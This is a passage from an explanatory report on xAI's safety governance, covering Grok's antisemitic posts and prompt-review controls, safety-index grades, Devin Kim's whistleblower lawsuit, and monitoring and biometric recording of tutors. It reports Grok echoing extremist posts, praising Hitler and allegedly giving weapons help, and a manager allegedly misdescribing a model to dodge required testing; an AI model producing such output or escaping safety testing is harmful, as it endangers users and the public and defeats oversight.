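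xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. These measures addressed the weakness that the February incident had exposed three months earlier.

On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks across X, and xAI had to change the chatbot (Nolan, 2026). The company apologised four days later. It said that an update to code that fed instructions to the Grok account had been live for 16 hours and had made the chatbot echo users' posts, including extremist ones. It also said that the underlying language model was not at fault. xAI removed the old code, reworked the system around it and published a new system prompt.

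xAI did not call this update unauthorised. The checks it had promised in May would stop an employee acting alone, but they would do little if the people who reviewed a change approved it or did not test its effects. Who reviewed the July update, and whether anyone on the safety staff saw it beforehand, xAI did not say. The fault also lasted 16 hours, eight weeks after the company had promised constant monitoring and at about the time it was telling the institute that it could restore an earlier model within 12. That ability applied to the model itself, and the fault lay in the surrounding code, so the two times are not strictly comparable. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after the posts.

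In a letter to xAI that month (U.S. Senate, 2025), lawmakers asked what safety tests the company completed before it updated Grok. They also asked whether it had followed a different process for the 14 May update, after which they said Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial.

An unnamed former employee told The Verge, according to AIChief's summary of the interview, that xAI's engineers pushed changes straight to the live product and that for a long time no human reviewed them. The person did not say when this was. The description fits Babuschkin's account of February but is hard to reconcile with xAI's statement in May that a review process already existed, unless engineers routinely ignored it.

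In its August framework, xAI presented Grok's exposure on X as a safety measure. The company wrote that it monitored the chatbot's public conversations and responded rapidly, and that this helped it find risks faster. Public use can reveal faults that internal testers miss, but relying on it as a main defence means that users encounter faults before anyone corrects them. Monitoring public conversations would also do little to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon in a private chat.

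### Grades for safety governance

The Future of Life Institute has graded xAI in each edition of its index. The company received a D− in December 2024, according to United Nations University, and a D in July 2025, with a score of 1.23 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The December 2025 and July 2026 editions show where it did worse.

| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
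| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D |
| Risk assessment | D | D− |
| Information sharing | C | D |
| Current harms | F | F |
| Existential safety | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of far more powerful AI. No company scored above a D+ in this category in either edition, so xAI's F there is less informative about the company than its other grades are.

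A change of reviewers explains little of the fall, since six of the seven people on the 2026 panel had also served in December. The institute added two indicators in 2026, but both concern current harms, where xAI already had an F. Missing information may explain more. xAI answered both surveys in 2025 but did not respond to the one in 2026, and *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) noted that the grades rely largely on public material and what companies disclose. xAI also lost senior safety staff and faced a scandal over sexualised images between the two editions.

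The criticism of governance was consistent, however. The institute asked xAI in December 2025 to assign responsibilities for risk, and in 2026 a reviewer still found no "defined decision-making authority" and no advisory, audit or oversight body. The institute also recorded that in May 2024 xAI had given up its status as a benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public benefit as well as to profit. The company still described itself as one in court until May 2025.

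### Reporting a safety concern

In its published answers to the 2025 survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private. Human resources ran the process and needed management's approval to investigate a report. The policy covered credible safety concerns and pressure to suppress them, and it protected people who reported in good faith, even if they turned out to be wrong. It protected only current employees, which would exclude tutors who worked through outside agencies.

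The policy also did not allow anonymous reports. xAI had promised in its February draft to let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, and it repeated the promise in August, a few weeks after the survey answers appeared. Someone on a safety team of three would have particular reason to want anonymity, since managers could easily guess who had complained about a test result.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored the quality of xAI's whistleblowing policy at 1.0 out of 10, against 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. The reviewers' usual caveat about missing answers matters less here because the institute used a survey xAI had completed in late 2025, although any good provision xAI had not disclosed would still have scored zero. xAI received zero on all four items specific to AI, including protection for staff who report a breach of the company's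 own safety framework. California's frontier AI law now requires an anonymous channel for reporting some of these concerns and monthly updates to the person who raised them.

xAI did better than OpenAI on one point. It told the institute that its employment and severance agreements contained no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing AI risks, whereas OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures. That left xAI's staff freer on paper to speak outside the company than to get a concern investigated inside it, where HR had no deadline for responding and no arrangement for consulting AI experts. Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, says he took them to his supervisors, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

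## The firing of Devin Kim and his lawsuit

Kim's lawsuit is the most detailed public account of what happened when an xAI employee complained about safety, and nearly all of it comes from his side. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California state court in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. Public statements by Kim and his current employer confirm his role at xAI, and his own post confirms the month he left. Everything below about who said what inside xAI is an allegation.

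### An early engineer

Kim studied computer science at the University of Virginia, then worked at Amazon and at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. At Scale AI he led a project that produced data for teaching OpenAI's systems to detect harmful material such as violence and pornography. Before accepting a job at xAI, he asked to speak to Guodong Zhang, a cofounder, and Dan Hendrycks, the outside safety adviser, about how the company handled risk.

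Kim started in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, and reported directly to Musk. He lived in the office for the first four months. One of his first projects was Starfleet Academy, a platform that thousands of people later used and where AI tutors came to do much of their work. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead research tools, gave him a team, and made the cofounder Jimmy Ba his supervisor. He then led the creation of Nebula, a tool that let researchers inspect a model's behaviour and compare the results of experiments.

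Most of this work helped xAI improve Grok faster, so it gives little reason to think Kim was inclined to oppose the company's pace. It also let him learn how colleagues tested the models. He began working full-time on safety in July 2025.

### The warnings

Kim dates his first protest to the month of his promotion. The complaint gives this sequence, none of which xAI has publicly confirmed:

| Date | What Kim says he raised | With whom |
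|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Too little staff and support for AI safety, after the release of Grok's image generator | Hendrycks, Ba |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks; similar issues with Ba |
| From June 2025 | Early signs of political and racial bias in Grok | Ba |
| July 2025 | A need for stronger biological-risk tests and for training Grok to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, a research team leader |
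| August 2025 | A written report on discrimination in the model | The legal department, Zhang, Alex Pan of the AI safety team; Ba received a copy |
| August–September 2025 | Presentations of the findings | Hendrycks, the safety team, the head of legal Lily Lim, later Musk |

The bias findings came from a study that Kim began with Hendrycks in June 2025. He sought Paster's approval first because he considered the subject sensitive at xAI. After Grok praised Hitler on 8 July, Kim moved to the AI safety team full-time, where he continued the study and helped collect data on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

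Kim says that by September he had confirmed that the latest Grok systematically discriminated against certain racial groups because of how xAI had trained it. He does not name the groups or give any test results, and the complaint does not include the report, so outsiders cannot judge how large the effect was or whether the method was sound.

Kim also disputes xAI's explanation that faulty code, not the underlying model, caused the July posts. He blames clumsy instructions that xAI wrote to counter a possible bias in its Grok 4 models, at a time when Musk wanted models that rejected anything he regarded as "woke". He believes xAI should have corrected the model's training instead of trying to cover the problem with instructions. However, xAI launched Grok 4 only after the posts, and Kim does not explain whether the account on X was already running it.

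### The dismissal and the farewell post

On Friday 12 September 2025 Kim briefed Musk on the project. He says Musk wondered aloud whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. Musk said he had asked Ba to name one rubric, or scoring guide, that the company used, and Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate their work to xAI's leaders the following week.

Ba came to Kim's desk on Monday evening and took him to an interview room downstairs. According to Kim, Ba said the safety project was "not working out" and that they should go their separate ways. Kim called Hendrycks, who objected that there was no basis for firing him. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired and left the room. A human resources representative took Kim's laptop and escorted him out.

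Kim says Hendrycks called later that night to say that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal. Kim also wrote to Musk to ask for his job back, but says Musk did not reply.

Kim hinted at none of this in his public farewell. "September was my last month at xAI!" he wrote on X on 3 October. LatestLY's *Elon Musk's xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* quotes the opening lines of the post. Kim said he had been one of the first members of the post-training team and had later led research tooling, and he praised the systems his team had built. He recalled standing at a whiteboard with the cofounder Igor Babuschkin on his first day.

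xAI's lawyers could quote this cheerful tone against him. It would not prove much, because an engineer who needs another job has good reason to leave politely, and Kim says he had tried to return. The post is more useful for confirming his role and the timing of his exit eight months before he sued.

### The allegations against Ba

Ba, who left xAI in February 2026, is the central figure in the complaint, though Kim did not sue him personally. The broadest allegation is that he rejected safeguards. When Kim, Hendrycks and others described flaws in the model and asked for more protection, Ba allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless". He also allegedly showed no concern that Grok could help someone develop anthrax, and resisted guardrails for Grok 4 shortly before its release. These allegations are among the easier ones to check because Kim says other people raised the same issues, and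 those people could testify about Ba's answers.

The best-known remark Kim attributes to Ba is that "AI will kill us all anyway". Kim says Ba made it around the autumn of 2024 and added that he wanted to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as fast as possible. Ba may have meant the remark as a bleak joke, but if he was serious, it was a startling view for the head of the company's AI safety work. It came before Kim's first recorded complaint and about a year before the dismissal, so it is better evidence of Ba's attitude than of why he fired Kim.

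Kim alleges that around August 2025 Ba misdescribed aspects of Grok Code 1, a model for writing software, to avoid testing that European Union rules required, and that Musk "ultimately had to intervene". He does not identify the rules, but they are most likely those of the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The act requires developers of models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, including by red teaming, and to assess and reduce the dangers. Whether a model falls into that class depends partly on the computing power used to train it, so a company could in principle avoid these requirements by misdescribing how it built a model.

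Kim does not say that this happened, or which aspects Ba misdescribed, to whom, or what Musk did about it. Financial Express wrote that Ba had misrepresented "metrics", and LatestLY referred to "model data", both more precise than the complaint's phrase, "aspects of the model". Both outlets were summarising the suit, so neither independently supports the allegation. Kim also does not list the episode among the matters he reported to his superiors. The episode may help him show that Ba was hostile to testing, but it is not one of the disclosures for which he says xAI punished him.

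In the same passage, Kim alleges that Ba would rather release an unsafe model than a poorly performing one. Kim is paraphrasing and does not quote Ba. Many executives might say something similar about a minor flaw, so the remark is damning only if Ba was talking about a serious danger.

### Why Musk appears as an ally

Kim's lawyers write that Musk "expected xAI to follow the law" and to carry out proper safety testing, and that Ba disobeyed him. This description helps their case. If testing was Musk's policy, Kim was reporting a manager who had broken it, and xAI would find it harder to argue that Kim had merely refused to accept a business decision. The description also means that Kim took his findings to the person best able to correct the problem, a kind of report that California law protects.

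There may also be a tactical benefit, since jurors who admire Musk would not have to find against him personally, and SpaceX could settle by blaming someone who no longer works there. The companies would still be liable if Kim won, because an employer is responsible for a manager's unlawful decision to fire someone.

The complaint makes its portrait of Musk as an owner who put testing first less convincing. It traces the July posts partly to his campaign against "woke" answers, and it contains no written order from him on testing. He also let the dismissal stand, three days after he had questioned Ba's competence in front of Kim. The best support for the lawyers' version is his alleged intervention over Grok Code 1, which has no public source besides the complaint. His 36-hour deadline for the first Grok also weakens the portrait, though he set it almost two years earlier.

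### What California law requires

The main claim rests on section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code, which bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected breach of a law or regulation to the authorities, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a breach, but does not have to prove that one took place. The protection applies even when reporting problems is part of the job, which matters for someone on a safety team.

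A second provision, section 1102.6, sets out who must prove what:

1. Kim must show that his reports were more likely than not a contributing factor in his dismissal. They need not have been the only reason or the main one.
2. xAI must then show, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This is a higher standard than the one Kim has to meet.

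The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that courts must use this test, and that employees do not have to prove the employer's stated reason was false. If xAI produced messages from early August in which managers agreed to close the bias study because its method was unreliable, and to dismiss Kim at the same time, that might be enough for xAI to win even if Ba also resented Kim's complaints. xAI would find it much harder to rely on a reason that nobody had written down before the dismissal.

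Kim's second claim is under section 98.6. Since 2024, courts applying that section have had to presume retaliation when an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a protected report. Kim's August report and his meeting with Musk both took place within 90 days of his firing. xAI can rebut the presumption with evidence that it fired him for another reason.

None of this protects an employee just for warning that a product is dangerous. Kim's lawyers therefore had to connect each of his worries to a law, and some connections are stronger than others. For weapons, they cite a federal ban on giving instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction to someone the supplier knows is planning a violent crime. A developer whose chatbot has millions of users will seldom know what one of them intends. The lawyers allege that xAI "knew or had reason to know", a looser standard than the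 ban's.

On discrimination, they cite a section of the state's Government Code on AI. It closely matches the subject of Kim's warnings and names both bias and bioterrorism, but the passage they quote describes what "should" happen and reads more like a statement of policy than a prohibition. Their consumer-protection argument may be simpler. Kim believed that xAI was telling customers Grok was safe and unbiased when it was neither, and a company can break the law by misdescribing its product even if nobody has been harmed yet. A jury would still have to decide whether he reasonably thought in 2025 that he was reporting unlawful conduct. He sent his findings to the legal department, which suggests that he did, but most of the warnings in the complaint describe dangers without mentioning any law.

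California narrowed this gap two weeks after Kim lost his job, when the governor signed a frontier AI law on 29 September 2025. The law, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, without requiring them to point to another law that the company has broken. Kim could have used such a rule for his warnings about biological weapons, though probably not for the bias study.

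The other three claims are for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith that the law implies in every contract. In the last of these, Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, so that shares it had promised him would not become his. He does not give the amount or the vesting date. This second motive does not defeat the whistleblower claim, because retaliation needs only to have contributed to the firing, but it gives a jury a financial explanation unrelated to safety. Kim seeks a jury trial and unspecified compensatory and punitive damages.

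Kim did not go to a regulator or the press while he worked at xAI. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, an article published by a law firm, says a ruling in his favour could reinforce protection for Californians who raise safety concerns only inside their company.

### The strength of the evidence

The timing supports Kim's case. Ba fired him one working day after Kim briefed Musk and shortly before Kim was due to present to the leadership. Ba allegedly named the safety project as the reason. If Hendrycks is right that Ba then offered a series of other explanations, a jury could infer that Ba was hiding the real one.

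xAI can point to a longer history. Kim had complained for nine months without losing his job, and the company had let him join the safety team and work on the study full-time. The findings had already reached the legal department and Musk, so firing him could not have kept them from the people in charge. Another possible defence is that xAI was reorganising in September 2025, when it laid off more than 500 tutors who worked on the sort of platform Kim had built. That would fit poorly with what he says Ba told him.

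Ba may also have acted out of wounded pride. By Kim's account, Musk had just told one of Ba's subordinates that Ba did not understand evaluation. Ba may have known of that exchange and removed a rival, which would be petty but not necessarily illegal. It would count as retaliation if he was angry that Kim had taken safety findings to Musk, and the two motives would be difficult to separate.

Hendrycks is the most important witness apart from Ba, because he was on the telephone during the dismissal. He is not disinterested, because he runs the Center for AI Safety, which now employs Kim. The center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced Kim's appointment to the new post a week before the suit. It described him as joining "from xAI" and mentioned neither the dismissal nor the coming lawsuit.

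Kim therefore works for the man whose testimony he needs, at an organisation that warns about companies like xAI. That gives both men a reason to present his departure as a matter of principle. But it cannot explain why Kim complained in 2024 and 2025, and Hendrycks may have hired him because he had seen Kim's conduct at xAI. Phone records would show whether the two calls took place, and the August report and the message to Musk should still exist. All of these would be better evidence than either man's memory. A Center for AI Safety announcement of a later appointment still quotes Kim as president.

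Kim seems to have timed his lawsuit to put pressure on SpaceX, which he named as a defendant on the ground that it had taken on xAI's liabilities. He filed three days before SpaceX sold shares to the public, when bad publicity could do the most damage and the company had the most reason to settle. California allows two years to sue for wrongful termination, so no deadline forced him to file that week. The timing is some evidence of his legal strategy but little evidence of whether his account is true.

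Kim says that most of the safety team left xAI after his dismissal. Other reports partly support this, describing the loss of senior safety staff by early December 2025, but they do not link the departures to Kim.

### Responses and the state of the case

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, according to its story in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Financial Express also found no formal comment from either company, and neither outlet's report contains a reply from Ba. His side of the meeting on 15 September, including any reason he would give for the dismissal, is missing from the public record.

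By early December 2026, the press had not reported a formal answer, a motion to dismiss, a settlement or a ruling. Reporters seldom cover routine filings in a county court, so the companies may have responded to the complaint without press coverage.

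## Monitoring software on tutors' computers, July 2025

Kim worked in xAI's office on a laptop that human resources could take back. Most AI tutors worked from home, and many used their own computers. In early July 2025, two months before Kim lost his job, xAI told the tutors to install Hubstaff, a commercial program that tracks how people spend their working hours. Business Insider first reported the order, and most of the details below come from its reporting.

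### The order

xAI gave the tutors until Friday 11 July, three days after Grok's antisemitic posts on X. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI sparks employee backlash over mandatory surveillance software* (2025) noted that the order was not limited to company laptops. Staff who used their own machines had to comply as well.

That clause caused most of the trouble. xAI issued Chromebooks to some tutors but was short of them. A tutor who had never received one had to either install the monitoring program on a personal laptop, which might also hold tax returns, medical letters and family photographs, or miss the deadline.

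### What Hubstaff can record and what xAI said it would

Employers choose most of Hubstaff's settings, so a company may use only some of its features. The middle column below is based on Hubstaff's current product descriptions, which may differ in detail from the 2025 version.

| | What Hubstaff can record | What xAI said it would record |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and applications | Yes, if the employer turns this on | Yes, during working hours |
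| Screen | Up to three screenshots every ten minutes, if the employer turns this on | Screen capture would be on |
| Mouse and keyboard | How much input there is, but not the words typed | Not listed |
| Location | Only through the mobile app | Not listed |
| Webcam and microphone | No | Not listed |

News reports often say that Hubstaff tracks keystrokes, which can mean either recording what someone types or only detecting that they are typing. Hubstaff says that it detects keyboard and mouse use but never records what someone types. TechRadar's review likewise describes a count of keystrokes and mouse movements. Not recording the text helps protect passwords, which usually appear on screen as dots, but a screenshot would still show the text of an email. At its highest setting, Hubstaff could take 18 screenshots an hour, or 144 in an eight-hour day. The rate xAI chose is not known.

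Hubstaff turns the count into a percentage and generally regards anything above 50% as good, though it warns that healthy levels vary by role. The figure can mislead because a tutor who is checking a long answer about contract law, or watching a video that Grok has to describe, may hardly touch the keyboard for twenty minutes. Nobody has reported that xAI judged tutors by the percentage.

Some features limit the intrusion. According to Hubstaff's *Transparency first*, the program records nothing while its timer is stopped, and workers can see the same data as their managers. On a personal computer the worker normally starts and stops the timer, so the program mainly captures what appears on the screen during paid hours, plus anything a tutor does after forgetting to stop it. Hubstaff also says that people can delete their own screenshots without asking an administrator, but its compliance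 page makes deletion "subject to permissions". The employer sets those permissions, so whether tutors could delete screenshots depended on xAI.

Hubstaff advises clients in health care and finance to run its software on company-owned devices. xAI was in neither industry, but it was hiring specialists in both fields. A doctor who tutored Grok on a laptop also used for patient records would have faced much the same risk as those clients.

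*Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data*, a study made public in May 2026, tested nine monitoring services. Researchers signed up for each as an employer, logged in as workers and recorded where the software sent information. All nine services passed identifying details, such as names and email addresses, to outside companies. Recipients across the nine services included Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Each service also exposed information about workers' online activity, such as IP addresses and device details, to between 14 and 54 outside web domains. Northeastern University, where some of the researchers work, lists Hubstaff among the nine.

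Hubstaff did better than most services on disclosure. It was one of only two that publicly named any of the companies receiving data, although both lists were incomplete. The study does not show that outside parties received workers' screenshots. The tutors could not have known of the study when they objected, but it supports their worry about personal machines more than xAI's assurances about working hours did.

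### The stipend and the separate login

xAI offered worried tutors two ways round the problem. There was a $50 monthly stipend, and they could create a separate login on their own computer and work only from that.

The stipend did little to protect tutors' privacy. It came to $300 over a six-month contract, which might cover a basic second laptop by the end of the job but would not be enough to buy one by 11 July. Some tutors may have been entitled to such a payment anyway, because California law requires employers to reimburse employees for business expenses.

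The separate login was the better offer because it addresses fairly well the fear that screenshots would accidentally capture non-work material. Windows and macOS both allow several user accounts on one computer, each with its own files, browser history and open windows. If a tutor installs Hubstaff under the work account and stays in that account while the timer runs, screenshots should show only work.

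A separate account does not address the objection that an employer should not install software on a computer it does not own. The tutor still has to trust that the program stays within its account, keep work and personal use separate for as long as the contract lasts, and suffer the consequences of any mistake. A company laptop solves all of these problems, and xAI was responsible for fixing the shortage of Chromebooks.

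### The protest and the partial change

Tutors objected on xAI's internal Slack, and one announced there that they would resign over the order. In *Musk's AI firm U-turns on personal device monitoring policy*, Stephens (2025) wrote that at least one employee had threatened to quit, while Storyboard18 treated the resignation as having already happened. The Slack announcement does not establish that the person left.

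After Business Insider asked xAI about the order, the company let tutors who had requested a company computer wait until it arrived before installing Hubstaff. The change applied only to those tutors, and xAI kept the monitoring, so Stephens's headline was too strong in calling it a U-turn.

The order of events suggests that xAI responded more to a reporter's questions than to its own staff, although the Slack complaints may have contributed and xAI has not explained the change. This is awkward for a company whose whistleblowing policy did not allow anonymous reports. Some staff had already described the tutors' work to the press. A tutor who contacted a journalist or a regulator from a monitored laptop with the timer running could leave a record of the site and perhaps a screenshot of the message. There is no evidence that xAI used Hubstaff to look for such contacts, but a cautious tutor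 would still have had reason to use another device.

### What Hubstaff added to Rippling and Starfleet

xAI already had two ways to count tutors' time. One was Rippling, a commercial system that companies use for payroll and personnel records. The other was Starfleet, apparently the annotation platform that Kim's complaint calls Starfleet Academy. Rippling could show that a tutor had claimed eight hours, and Starfleet could show how much of that time went into tasks on the platform.

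Neither could show what happened in between. A history specialist who took fifty minutes over one answer may have been checking a date in a journal article, or shopping online. Hubstaff could show which, because it records the other sites and applications a person uses as well as the screen. It could also reveal that a tutor was pasting in answers from a rival chatbot, which would spoil the training material xAI was paying for. These are ordinary reasons for an employer to want such a tool, especially an employer that rarely saw its hourly workers.

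They are weaker reasons for taking screenshots. A list of sites and applications would catch most of the shopping, and reviewers could check the quality of the answers directly. Screenshots also showed the contents of whatever window was open, which on a personal laptop could include private material.

### The law on monitoring staff

Employment lawyers quoted by Business Insider described a balance between employers' legitimate interest in knowing how staff spend their paid time and employees' right to privacy. Employers generally do best when they have a clear business reason for monitoring, tell staff what they will collect, and collect no more than that reason requires. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (2026), a research review, similarly accepts that firms may monitor staff to protect secrets or enforce rules, and examines when such monitoring becomes disproportionate.

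In *Your boss’s monitoring app didn’t just watch you* (Bussewitz, 2026), Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that people should expect some monitoring on a computer their employer issued. That expectation is much harder to defend for a laptop that a tutor bought before joining xAI.

The tutors' rights also depended on where they lived, because they worked from home and the United States has no single law on workplace monitoring. Bussewitz lists New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine among the states that require employers to tell workers about monitoring. For a tutor in New York, a written order to install Hubstaff might itself have largely met that requirement, which does not give workers a right to refuse. Maine now also restricts visual monitoring inside an employee's home unless the job requires it. A compliance manager told Bussewitz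 that a telehealth nurse's camera would be allowed, but a webcam added to ordinary desk work almost certainly would not. It is less clear whether repeated screenshots count as visual monitoring, and Hubstaff's customers may have to answer that question.

European law on monitoring employees is much stricter than the law in most of the United States. Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026), citing a Reuters report, says that Italy bans electronic monitoring of employees' productivity and that German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* explains that workers covered by the EU's data protection rules can also require an employer to tell them what data it holds on them and on what legal basis. If any of xAI's agency tutors lived in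 the EU and the order reached them, xAI or the agency would have needed a far better justification for monitoring them than for monitoring tutors in most of the United States.

### Scale AI

xAI was not the first company to watch annotators in this way. Scale AI, where Kim used to work, has used Hubstaff too, as Business Insider noted. Its annotators have since taken the issue of control to court.

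Steve McKinney, a former annotator, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, and that the company docked pay when a task ran over its time estimate and moved people to worse-paid projects without notice. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* summarizes the case but does not name the software. King & Siegel is a law firm that represents workers and invites annotators to contact it, so it has an interest in making such claims look strong.

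The screenshots mattered in that case because Scale AI treated its annotators as independent contractors, with no right to overtime or a minimum wage. Under California's "ABC test", a worker counts as an employee unless the company can prove three things, including that the worker is free from its control. Taking screenshots of people's screens is evidence of control, which makes it harder for a company to argue that they are independent contractors. Scale AI denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the court has preliminarily approved the settlement.

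McKinney's argument would not have helped most xAI tutors, because xAI advertised for full-time staff and an employer may supervise its employees. It might have been more useful to the tutors who came through agencies, but they would first have had to show that xAI, and not only the agency, controlled their work.

### Meta's tracking of its own staff

In 2026 Meta extended close tracking to its own engineers, but for a different purpose. On 21 April it told US employees that software called the Model Capability Initiative would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. Meta wanted examples of people choosing from menus and using keyboard shortcuts so that AI agents could learn to operate a computer.

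Scale AI links the two stories. Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025 and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Wang said in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to building the abilities he wanted in AI models.

Meta's programme was more intrusive than xAI's order in some ways and less in others. It recorded keystrokes themselves, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, told staff that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. But it ran only on company machines, according to Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’*, and Meta promised not to use the data to assess performance. By contrast, the purpose of xAI's order was to supervise tutors' work. Nobody has reported that xAI trained Grok on Hubstaff's records, although it did record tutors' faces and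 voices to train Grok in a separate effort called Project Skippy.

More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the programme. In June the company let people pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes while they handled something sensitive, but the organisers rejected this as too little. Then an engineer found that staff across the company could open the collected data, including private conversations. Bosworth had earlier described it as "tightly controlled". Meta switched the programme off within hours, and *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the halt on 22 June. In mid-September, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) still described the programme as suspended, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned.

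The petition had far more signatures than xAI had tutors who could object, and many of the signers had permanent jobs, but it won only the half-hour pause. Meta stopped the programme only when it failed to protect the data. It is still unclear what Meta did with the material. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, summarising Business Insider, reports that a manager said in July that it had not gone into the latest models, while Bosworth told a staff meeting the same month that it had proved more useful than expected.

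## Recordings of employees' faces and voices for training Grok

In April 2025, xAI asked its tutors to record their faces and voices in what it called Project Skippy. Business Insider obtained internal documents and reported in July that more than 200 employees had taken part.

Over about a week, participants held 15- to 30-minute video conversations in pairs. One person, the "host", stood in for a virtual assistant, and the other was the "user". Hosts tried to stay still and well framed, while users could call from a phone or a computer and move around as they would when talking to a friend. xAI wanted imperfect footage, with background noise and sudden movements, because a model trained only on clean video may perform poorly on video from an ordinary person's camera.

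The stated aim was to teach Grok to read faces, including how people react to one another and express themselves. Recordings of the users suit that aim well. Judging from the set-up, recordings of the hosts seem more useful for teaching an on-screen assistant how to look while it listens and speaks.

### The assurances and the consent form

The engineer who led the project told participants that their faces would never reach the version of Grok that customers use. xAI also told them it would not use the recordings to create a digital double of anyone.

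By signing the consent form, participants granted xAI perpetual access to the recordings and allowed it to use their likeness in commercial products. The Wall Street Journal later published more of the wording. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Employees Were Reportedly Compelled to Give Biometric Data*, tutors granted "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, sub-licensable, royalty-free license".

| Term | What it permits |
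|---|---|
| Perpetual | xAI can go on using the recordings after the tutor leaves, with no end date |
| Worldwide | xAI can use them in any country |
| Non-exclusive | Tutors can still license their own face or voice to someone else |
| Sub-licensable | xAI can pass its rights to another company without asking the tutor again |
| Royalty-free | xAI owes the tutor no share of what a product earns |
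| Use in commercial products | The tutor's likeness can appear in something xAI sells |

The last term contradicts the engineer's assurance. He described xAI's plans in April 2025, while the form set out what the company could do if those plans changed. In a dispute, a court would normally start with the signed document, although a tutor could argue that they signed because of the spoken promise.

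The Hans India's *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Backlash Over Biometric Data Use for Flirtatious Chatbot*, which also retells the Journal's report, says that one employee asked whether xAI could later sell their likeness or reuse it without their consent. The sub-licensing term gave xAI considerable room to do so. The term may matter more now that SpaceX has bought xAI, because it could allow SpaceX to receive the recordings without employees signing anything new.

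It is less clear whether a tutor could withdraw after signing, because a "perpetual" licence has no end date but may still be revocable. When several employees asked about withdrawing at a staff meeting, the project leader told them to contact the people listed on the second slide, according to MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion*.

### Ani and Rudi

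In July 2025 xAI launched its first "companions", animated characters that talk to Grok's users. Ani is a flirtatious young woman in the style of anime, and Rudi is a red panda. Business Insider found no proof that xAI had used the Skippy recordings to make either of them.

The Journal published its own investigation in November with stronger evidence, a recording of an April staff meeting. At the meeting, Lily Lim, a company lawyer, told employees that xAI was developing avatars for Grok's users to talk to. She said the company would need biometric data (measurements of a person's body or voice) to teach the avatars to act and appear human. Lim was well placed to know why xAI wanted the data. She was then a product and privacy lawyer at xAI and became its head of legal in August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Names Former Rocket Scientist New Legal Affairs Head* (2025).

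The two reports are compatible. Business Insider could not connect the recordings to the avatars, and the Journal later reported that a company lawyer had made that connection. Her statement is good evidence of what xAI intended in April, but it does not establish which recordings engineers used three months later. The Journal went further and described employees "whose biometric data was used to train the avatars", in a passage quoted in The Daily Beast's *Musk Ordered Staff to Hand Over Biometric Data*. Some of these employees disliked how sexual Ani's replies were. Gizmodo, MediaPost and The Daily Beast retell the Journal's article, but none mentions an engineer or training record that confirms the data was used.

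xAI could have trained Ani on the recordings and still kept its assurances. From hundreds of conversations, a model can learn when people blink, pause or tilt their heads, and a cartoon character can then move in the same way without resembling any of them. No tutor's face would have reached production, and no tutor would have a digital double. A tutor who was happy to help Grok recognise a smile might still have refused to help build a companion like Ani.

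xAI did not dispute any of these details. Gizmodo attributed its reply, "Legacy Media Lies", to a spokesperson. The Daily Beast received the same three words within seconds as an automatic response, so they are not much of a denial.

### Whether tutors could refuse

The Journal's story spread quickly. The OECD's *xAI Compels Employees to Surrender Biometric Data for Flirtatious AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in an automatically compiled database of AI incidents, lists coverage by 17 outlets between 5 and 8 November. Several headlines used words such as "forced" or "compelled". Much of this coverage repeats the Journal's findings, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence, which is more mixed than the headlines suggest.

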